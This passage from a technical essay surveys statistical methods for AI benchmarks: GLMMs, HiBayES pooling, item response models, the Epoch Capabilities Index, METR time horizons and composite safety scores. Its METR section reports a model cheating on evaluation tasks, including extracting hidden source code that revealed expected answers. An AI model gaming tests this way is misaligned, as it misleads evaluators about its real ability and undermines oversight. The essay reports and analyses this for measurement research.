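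NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The conventional method divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second, "regression-free" method also fits no model, but it uses the repeated trials and calculates the error separately for each estimand. The third is the GLMM, which NIST uses only for generalized accuracy.

The conventional intervals are much too wide for benchmark accuracy. They are valid for generalized accuracy, but they are somewhat wider than the regression-free intervals, and the GLMM's are the narrowest. All the methods give similar estimates of accuracy, so using the GLMM mostly changes how much uncertainty an evaluator reports. Some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

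The GLMM's extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that difficulties follow a particular distribution and that a hard question lowers every AI model's log-odds by the same amount. NIST claims the precision advantage only for a well-specified GLMM. An evaluator who doubts these assumptions can use the regression-free method, which gives a less precise interval that doesn't depend on them.

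The variance decomposition is informative even when the intervals barely change. The tested language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of penguin data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more between questions on the penguin task than on the logic task, but answers to the same question varied less between runs.

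This trade-off is partly arithmetic, because the two variances for a single AI model at 83% must add up to 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. Because of it, extra runs help more on the logic task, and extra questions help more on the penguin task.

NIST also uses the estimated item effects to check the benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels are poor even for people. The GLMM can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives evaluators a list of questions to inspect.

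### Partial pooling in HiBayES

Benchmarks often have more levels than items and runs. Items belong to subdomains, which belong to domains, and several AI models may answer every item. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for such nested data. Its central idea is *partial pooling*, in which the analyst assumes that domain effects come from a common distribution, rather than estimating each domain separately or treating them all as one. This moves each domain's estimate towards the common average, and moves it further if the domain has few items or if domains seem to differ little.

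Suppose an AI model passes 5 of 10 coding items and 8 of 10 reading items. The two results are 1.39 logits apart, but the sampling variance of that gap is about 1.03, so much of it may be luck. If domain effects have a standard deviation of σ, the gap between two domains has a variance of 2σ² before any data come in. Partial pooling multiplies the observed gap by approximately

2σ²/(2σ² + 1.03)

For σ = 1, the factor is 0.66, and the estimated gap falls to 0.92 logits, or about 20 percentage points instead of 30. With 1,000 items in each domain and the same accuracies, the factor would be over 0.99 and pooling would barely change the estimated gap.

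That second case resembles the first example in the paper, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimates were 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85). Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional standard errors as much narrower than these intervals, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval. Conventional 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, are nearly the same as theirs, at 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85.

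The overall score did change. Averaging all 8,025 marks gives about 0.78, because most of the items test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about 0.66, midway between the two domains, and its interval is wide enough to span both. The estimand has changed, since the first average weights items equally and the hierarchical estimate weights domains equally. The wide interval makes sense if coding and reasoning stand for a larger population of domains, but two domains provide very little evidence about such a population.

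In the second example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o took two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. Conventional t-tests favored GPT-4o on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The hierarchical intervals also favored GPT-4o, at 0.47 to 0.53 against 0.34 to 0.40 on DS-1000 and 0.80 to 0.83 against 0.75 to 0.78 on BoolQ. The AI Security Institute claims on its *HiBayES* web page that meaningful differences between the two disappeared, which doesn't match the intervals in the paper. Neither example includes an effect for individual items, so the comparison doesn't make use of the fact that both language models answered the same questions.

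In the third example, which uses repeated runs, four language models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, made 11,650 attempts at the 165 GAIA tasks. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary binomial model with a *beta-binomial* one, in which the chance of success for each combination of language model, task and effort level varies around the value that the effects predict. This extra variation allows success rates to cluster near 0 and 1.

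The beta-binomial model did best on WAIC, a criterion that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data and penalizes flexibility. The binomial model already had an effect for each task, so this result suggests that task difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, and that particular language models succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks.

The paper also takes this comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the model without reasoning effort was also binomial rather than beta-binomial, so its worse result can't be attributed to the missing reasoning effort alone. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are better evidence. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

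Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where partial pooling should matter most, but their examples don't test this use. The smallest benchmark in the first two examples has 257 items, and GAIA is small only in its number of attempts per task, which is about ten. The case for pooling with so little data is based on general experience with multilevel models in other sciences.

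One of their decision rules would also be risky with little data. If one language model's 95% interval lies entirely inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equivalently. Suppose one model passes 700 of 1,000 items and another passes 6 of 10. The interval for the first is about 0.67 to 0.73, and for the second, with a flat prior, about 0.31 to 0.83. Under this rule they would count as equivalent, even though hardly anything is known about the second. To claim equivalence, an analyst should check that the posterior for the difference lies within a margin too small to matter.

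### Item response models and repeated answers

Combining discriminations with repeated runs seems a natural next step. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) object that average accuracy ignores the randomness of language models' answers. They fit the 2PL with a new algorithm to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The algorithm ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and a standard package for item response models failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks. On another benchmark, MATH-500, the estimated difficulties mostly rose with human difficulty ratings, whereas NIST found a weak relationship on GPQA-Diamond.

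The data Qu and colleagues use contain only one right-or-wrong mark for each language model and item. The 50 replicates in the paper repeat the computations or simulations, not the language models' answers. As in any 2PL model, randomness enters only through the logistic formula. The formula includes a scale parameter that Qu and colleagues liken to sampling temperature, but doubling it has the same effect as halving every discrimination and every item intercept, so the marks alone can't determine it. The paper's method makes estimation faster but doesn't separate run-to-run noise from lasting differences between items. Qu and colleagues also leave error bounds on the estimates to future work.

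To separate them, an item response model would need the number of passes out of k runs for each AI model and item, and a term for the AI model's own lasting deviation on that item:

log(P/(1 − P)) = aᵢ(θ_m − bᵢ) + w_mi

Without w_mi, the likelihood treats 50 runs of ten items like one run each of 500 items, so the standard error of θ keeps shrinking as runs are added. When w_mi is included, repeated runs show how well an AI model does on those ten items, but it remains uncertain whether those items happened to suit it. The beta-binomial model for GAIA includes a similar extra source of variation but has no discrimination parameters.

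### How much the prior decides

Luettgau and colleagues respond to the complaint that priors drive small-sample results. They argue that using priors at least makes assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them, and that a uniform prior is often implausible too. They recommend mildly informative priors and *prior predictive checks*, in which the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates scores from them, and checks whether the scores are believable.

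These checks catch some mistakes. For example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on the log-odds puts 77% of its probability on accuracies below 5% or above 95%, even though it may look vague and harmless. Simulated scores would show this immediately.

The priors in HiBayES show why the objection has some force. In the first example, the standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 logits. Coding and reasoning were about 1.8 logits apart, but with thousands of marks, the data overrode the prior and the domain estimates hardly moved. They would have moved a great deal with only 5 of 10 coding items and 8 of 10 reading items correct. For those scores, σ = 0.1 reduces the pooling factor to about 0.02 and the estimated gap to 0.03 logits, which is less than one percentage point, compared with about 20 points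 when σ = 1.

A prior predictive check might have flagged this prior if the analyst already knew roughly how far apart coding and reading scores tend to be. But the check can't show how much the posterior depends on the prior, so the analyst also has to refit the model with other reasonable priors. If the estimated gap ranges from less than one point to 20 points across these priors, 20 items are too few to determine it. With only two domains, it may be better not to pool and to accept wider intervals for each.

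More data of the same kind won't always reduce the prior's influence. In the GAIA example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 ran only without extra reasoning, so the data contain no information about how reasoning effort would affect them. Their estimated effects are near zero because the priors are centred on zero. Hardy and colleagues similarly warn that a prior can produce a leaderboard estimate comparing groups of systems that share no AI models, scaffolds or benchmarks, but it can't supply the missing evidence. They check which parts of the data are connected, and they refit the model with other priors and with each benchmark left out in turn.

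## Putting many benchmarks on one capability scale

An item response model can compare AI models that were tested on different items, as long as the analyst knows how difficult the items are. When the items are whole benchmarks, the analyst has to estimate their difficulty from the scores. Developers seldom run old models on new benchmarks, and they often skip benchmarks that have become too easy for their newest models, so a table of every model's score on every benchmark is mostly empty.

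Averaging whatever scores exist favors models that took easy tests. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives an example with two systems. One has an ability of 2.0 and takes only hard items (average difficulty 1.0), while the other has an ability of −0.5 and takes only easy items (average difficulty −1.5). Each system's ability is one unit above the average difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both score about 73%, although their abilities are 2.5 units apart.

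### Linking benchmarks

Suppose model P scores 70% on an old benchmark, model Q scores 55% on a new one, and no model has taken both. Under a logistic model with a slope of 1, P's ability is 0.85 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty, and Q's is 0.20 logits above the new one's. The data contain no information about the gap between the two difficulties, so we cannot compare P and Q.

A third model, R, takes both benchmarks and scores 80% on the old one and 40% on the new one. R's capability is therefore 1.39 logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and 0.41 below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 1.79 logits harder. That puts Q about 1.1 logits ahead of P, despite Q's lower score.

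Linking the benchmarks through R adds error. If each benchmark has 100 independent items, the standard error of Q's lead is 0.44, compared with 0.30 if the analyst knew the gap in difficulty exactly. Ten linking models like R would bring it down to 0.31. But if R's developer had trained it heavily for the new benchmark, that benchmark would look too easy and Q's estimate would be too low. More items wouldn't fix this, but linking models from several developers might.

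A joint model makes these comparisons for all models and benchmarks at once. An *anchor benchmark*, one with scores for both older and newer models, helps keep the scale consistent over time. Without one, comparing models released years apart requires a chain of intermediate comparisons, whose errors accumulate.

Kang simulated ten systems on ten items, with 100 trials of each item, and varied the share of missing results (up to 70%) and the spread of item difficulties. When weak systems tended to skip hard items and strong systems tended to skip easy ones, the rank correlation between average scores and true abilities fell as low as 0.24, while the 2PL's correlation stayed at 0.993 or above. When results were missing at random, the lowest correlation for average scores was 0.77. With no missing results, averaging ranked systems well however much item difficulty varied.

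These results favor the 2PL because Kang generated the data from a 2PL. No simulated system had a lasting strength or weakness on particular items, so the linking problem with R could not arise. Kang acknowledges that the simulation can't show that real benchmarks follow the model. The simulation also tests only rankings, not whether the 2PL's intervals are wide enough. The finding that averages fail is more secure because it depends only on unequal difficulties and a biased choice of tests.

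A joint model also can't correct for every kind of missing result. It can account for a benchmark's difficulty when a developer skips the benchmark because it is hard. But if the developer runs eight benchmarks and publishes only the four best results, the published scores overstate the AI model's ability, and the joint model's likelihood doesn't correct for that selection.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

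Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress, applies this approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the underlying statistical model:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of AI model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula with a benchmark in place of an item and an average score in place of the chance of passing.

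Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. They used regularized least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty works much like a prior.

As with the 2PL, the data don't determine the zero point or the unit. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. Ho and colleagues call WinoGrande the anchor because it fixes the scale, and it doesn't have to link old and new models. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the paper's scale they score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 index points.

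Fixing two models' scores in this way shifts the uncertainty about them to the other models' scores. If the true gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 10% larger than the estimate, a model listed at 170 should be at about 166, because the index measures its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in units of that gap.

Ho and colleagues computed the paper's error bars by moving one model's ability away from its best estimate until the fitting error rose by 5%. The width of a bar shows how strongly the scores constrain that ability. The 5% threshold is a convention, and unlike ordinary confidence intervals, the bars have no associated probability.

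Epoch AI uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its curves of expected benchmark scores at each index value. It draws a new set of scores at random from the observed ones, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results is a 90% confidence interval for the average score of models at that index value, so the scores of individual models can fall well outside it.

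Intervals from resampling single scores also reflect little of the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, because most benchmarks appear in every resample. Ho and colleagues tested this separately by dropping random subsets of benchmarks 100 times. The estimated rate of progress at the frontier was 0.55 units a year on the full data and mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 with benchmarks dropped. The trend is therefore fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, but the positions of individual models may not be.

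The method also omits scaffolds, although many of the scores come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. When a model had several scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest, which favors models that people tested more often.

Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues also compared abilities estimated from benchmarks that the large AI companies report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to about a fifth of a year of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

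### Why published values move

Because the index estimates everything jointly, a new score for one model can change the estimates for others. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new data.

An early Epoch AI table, based on 1,123 scores, put Grok 4 at 145.9 and o3 at 144.3. In the paper's fit, which uses more scores, both models have an ability of 2.51. That converts to about 146.4 on the early table's scale if Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep their values from that table. Grok 4's lead disappeared, and o3 rose by about two points, or roughly two months of frontier progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, so two points would be a difference of about a third in task length.

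So an index value should appear with the date of its fit, and a comparison between two models should use values from the same fit. This matters even more for anyone who uses the values as data in a later analysis.

### What is lost without item-level data

Epoch AI uses whole-benchmark scores because few benchmarks publish results for each question. This lets it cover many more benchmarks than a study of individual questions could. But a score of 60% then counts the same whether it comes from 50 questions or from the roughly 16,000 in MMLU, even though the sampling error is about 18 times as large with 50 questions.

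The weights also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. The split would change nothing in a 2PL fitted to individual items, because the likelihood is a product over items and doesn't depend on which benchmark each item belongs to.

A single curve can also hide the mix of items. In the earlier test, half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Expected accuracy is 50% at an ability of 0 and 94% at an ability of 4. A logistic curve that matches the test's level and slope at 0 reaches only 84% at an ability of 4, so an analyst using that curve would infer an ability of about 6.5 from a score of 94%. Real benchmarks usually have a smoother spread of difficulties, and a curve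 fitted to many scores would balance errors in the middle of the range against errors at the ends. The logistic shape is still an assumption, and Ho and colleagues found that straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well.

The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Guessing keeps multiple-choice scores well above 0%, and wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. An analyst with item-level data could find the faulty questions or add a guessing parameter for every question.

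The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse than predicted on a benchmark about locating photographs, and accounting for such differences requires a statistical model with several abilities.

### Floors and ceilings

Epoch AI's curves are nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, so scores there give little information about ability. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1% and a late version of GPT-4o scored 6%, although they were seven index points apart. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were also about seven points apart but scored 38% and 82%. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o mini both scored 91%, although they were about six points apart.

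The formula shows how fast precision falls. At a score of s, the curve rises by αs(1 − s) for each unit of ability. If scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of τ, a single score determines ability with a standard error of roughly

τ/(αs(1 − s))

The slope α is about 0.28 per index point in the middle of the OTIS curve. The paper's predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points across all benchmarks. If that holds for OTIS, a score of 50% determines a model's index value to within about 1.4 points, and a score of 95% determines it to within about 7.5.

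That is probably too pessimistic for high scores. A model predicted to score 95% can't score 10 points higher, so τ must shrink near 0% and 100%. If the only error came from sampling the questions, the standard error would be 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, instead of 5.3 times. The actual ratio is probably between 2.3 and 5.3, because faulty questions and differences in scaffolds still add error near 100%.

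Many benchmarks help only if some are at the right difficulty for the model. Suppose a strong model scores 98%, 97%, 95% and 50% on four benchmarks with the same slope and scatter. The last benchmark provides about 95% of the information about the model's ability, so the model's index value depends almost entirely on that one score, even though the model meets Epoch AI's minimum of four benchmarks.

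When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data show that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high, and these estimates also have the widest error bars.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than estimating it from AI results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. AI models are often several times faster than people.

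The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For a task that takes people time t, the model's chance of success is

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is an item response model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the slope β belongs to the AI model, whereas in the 2PL the discrimination belongs to the item. Since human times already give every task a place on the scale, METR can fit each AI model separately. There is no need for linking, and adding a new model doesn't move the old ones.

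The slope determines the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For β = 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. A model with this slope and a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If difficulty depended only on length, GPT-5 would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. METR allows for this in its intervals by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

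The intervals are wide. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The endpoints of the Mythos interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the Mythos interval is an extrapolation.

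Two models may not be equally good even if their intervals overlap. METR resamples separately for each model, although the models attempted the same tasks. Comparing the models task by task would cancel some of the shared error, as it does with accuracy.

The January figures were based on a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one GPT-4 version by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new horizons were generally within the old intervals, but this is only limited reassurance, because those intervals describe what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks and most of the tasks were the same. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

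### How much the analysis matters

In March, after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure, METR (2026) examined how its modelling choices affect the results. The procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too long a task length. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

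Other choices matter at least as much. The table shows their effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope for all AI models | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
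| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because a better record gives the model a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there have a large effect on the likelihood and flatten the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

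Using one slope for all AI models gave the best predictions for held-out task families, which suggests that separate slopes mostly add noise. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR takes this as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can matter. That seems right, since the same argument applies to any handful of long tasks.

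The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long on average, because tasks with overstated lengths are more likely to rank among the longest. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the data, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. It says the true reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

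METR notes that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published intervals, and it still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But nearly all the alternatives lower the 50% horizon of the strongest models, so the published estimates for those models are probably above the middle of the plausible range. A member of the team behind the measure had already complained in a January post (METR, 2026) that many people overstate its precision.

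### When the scoring rule decides the result

An interval can mean little if the scores behind it are in dispute, as they are for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

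As R&D World reports, the 50% horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, it is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle figure doesn't include the standard rule's result. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

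Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable estimate of how often the model completes tasks within the rules, but it understates ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as the same as doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, so if it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts overstate its ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* adds that discarding removed data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps to explain why the interval is so wide.

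More runs would not settle this, because an evaluator would still have to choose a scoring rule. The evaluator could report the horizon under each rule, or give the model a version of the task without the loophole.

METR has since moved towards other kinds of evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest in training a small language model and assessing a set of conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work.

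Longer tasks should raise the ceiling, although their lengths are again estimates. The open-ended tasks are harder to fit on the same scale. AI models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. If tasks that take people equally long differ this much in difficulty for AI, a single horizon depends heavily on how many of each kind the evaluator includes.

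## Composite safety scores when benchmarks measure different things

A single scale works fairly well for capability because AI models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on the others. Scores on safety benchmarks are less correlated, and the benchmarks test different things, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests, avoids stereotypes, or answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Evaluators still often average these scores into one safety score.

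HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, is a plain average of five benchmarks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, chose three that consist of harmful requests (HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam), one on social bias (BBQ), and one that mixes harmful requests with harmless lookalikes (XSTest). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six AI models, where 1 is the best possible:

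| AI model | Average of all five | HarmBench | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

HarmBench has a fifth of the weight in the composite score but accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok-4, because the two models score almost the same on the other benchmarks. A reader who sees only Grok-4's composite score of 0.84 cannot tell that it scored 0.40 on HarmBench.

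### The uncertainty of a weighted sum

A composite of K abilities is a weighted sum:

C = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K

The evaluator chooses the weights, and the posterior describes the uncertainty about the abilities. Let Σ be the posterior's *covariance matrix* (not a summation sign here), with the variance of each ability on the diagonal and the covariances between abilities elsewhere. The variance of the composite is then

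wᵀΣw

For two abilities, this equals w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂rσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and r is the correlation between the estimation errors. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and both weights are one half, the variance is 0.02 + 0.02r. The composite's standard deviation is therefore

- 0.14 if the errors are uncorrelated
- 0.17 if they have a correlation of 0.5
- 0.10 if they have a correlation of −0.5.

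The correlation between errors has the opposite effect on the difference between the two abilities. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 when the errors are uncorrelated, 0.20 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.35 when it is −0.5.

A shared judge is one source of correlated errors. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that language models used as judges share training data and conventions, so even a panel of them can make the same mistakes. If a judge tends to read evasive answers as refusals, it will overrate an AI model on refusing harmful requests and underrate it on answering harmless ones, and the two errors will partly cancel in the average. If the judge is too generous on both benchmarks, the errors add up.

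An analyst who fits each benchmark separately and treats the fits as independent sets the off-diagonal entries of Σ to zero, even if the same judge graded every benchmark.

### Correlated errors and correlated abilities

The correlation r is between the errors in the estimates for one AI model. It is easy to confuse with the correlation between two abilities across many AI models. For example, AI models that refuse more harmful requests may also tend to answer fewer harmless ones, even if the errors in measuring the two tendencies are unrelated.

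If the correlation across AI models is −0.7 and an analyst mistakenly uses it for r, the standard deviation in the example comes out as 0.08 instead of 0.14.

The prior connects the two correlations. An analyst who knows that two abilities tend to be correlated can build this into the prior, so that answers about one also inform the estimate of the other. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* describes this for an international school test, where the high correlations between reading, mathematics and science help to estimate all three.

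The less data there is, the more of the prior's correlation remains in the posterior. Suppose the prior gives each ability a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. The posterior correlation is about 0.05 if the answers alone would give each ability a standard error of 0.2, and about 0.46 if they would give a standard error of 1. With short tests, the estimates therefore depend heavily on how other AI models behave. An unusual AI model that is both strict about harmful requests and helpful with harmless ones would look more ordinary than it is.

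### Eight benchmarks and two or three abilities

Analysts can use *factor analysis* to check how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the method separates the variation in scores that tasks share from the variation specific to each task. The method accounts for the shared variation with a few unobserved *factors*. A benchmark's *loading* on a factor describes how strongly its scores rise or fall with that factor.

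*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies this to eight safety benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from 192 AI models to 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after removing items with no usable answers or no variation between AI models. They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, with priors to keep the item estimates stable. They then ran the factor analysis on the eight ability estimates for each of the 134 AI models with complete data.

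One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (refusing harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (answering harmless ones) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

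Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks are largely redundant. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, as AI models that refused harmful requests more often generally refused harmless ones more often too. Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but almost none with truthfulness (0.01).

A single factor fits badly by every criterion in the paper, but the choice between two and three is less clear. On one fit index, two factors scored 0.88, below the usual threshold of 0.95, while three scored 0.97. But one version of a test that compares the factors with those from random data supported only two.

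The researchers also fitted multidimensional item response models directly to the items. Adding a second ability raised the log-likelihood of held-out AI models' answers by 14,718, a third raised it by another 6,794, and a fourth by another 2,286. The two-ability model had the best BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers conclude that there are at least two abilities but say they cannot clearly decide between two and three.

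Another reason to doubt the third factor is that it may partly reflect how two of its benchmarks were scored. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, much like HarmBench, so one would expect it to belong with refusal strictness. Instead, it is grouped with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark that the study scored by string matching (looking for fixed text in the answer). The label "truthfulness" is also a little odd for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer, another test of refusal, though the researchers warn that their labels summarize the loadings and are not validated concepts.

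The paper also uses *person-fit statistics* to flag AI models whose pattern of passes and failures is unlikely given their estimated ability, for example because they behave differently on some items.

### What happens when the directions agree

An unweighted average of all eight benchmarks combines scores that point in opposite directions. When the researchers used 25 randomly chosen items to reproduce the ranking of AI models on the full composite, the rank correlation was 0.65. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised it to 0.82, a larger improvement than they got by replacing random selection with any of their methods for choosing informative items.

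Averaging opposing scores cancels the differences between AI models but not the measurement error. Suppose two abilities each have a standard deviation of 1 across AI models, with a correlation of −0.7. Their average has a variance of (1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.15, which is a standard deviation of 0.39. Reversing the scale of one ability makes the correlation 0.7 and raises the standard deviation of the average to 0.92. If a short test measures each ability with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 0.35 in both cases. The correlation between the estimated and true composites is then 0.74 before the reversal and 0.93 after it.

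But the reversed composite gives an AI model credit for refusing harmless requests, which hardly anybody wants from a safety score. The same happens if an analyst lets the data choose the best single dimension. The resulting score measures strictness well but is a poor guide to desirable behavior. In the one-ability item response model, HarmBench had a loading of 0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard had one of −0.64, so an AI model that refused everything would score near the top.

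The unreversed average of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is closer to what most people want, even though no single tendency lies behind it. It just takes more items to measure precisely. So I would not treat agreement between the parts as a requirement for every composite. — 

### Safety items that also measure reasoning

Some benchmarks measure an unintended ability along with the intended one. A multidimensional 2PL can represent this by giving each item a separate discrimination for each ability:

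P = σ(aᵢ₁θ₁ + aᵢ₂θ₂ − dᵢ)

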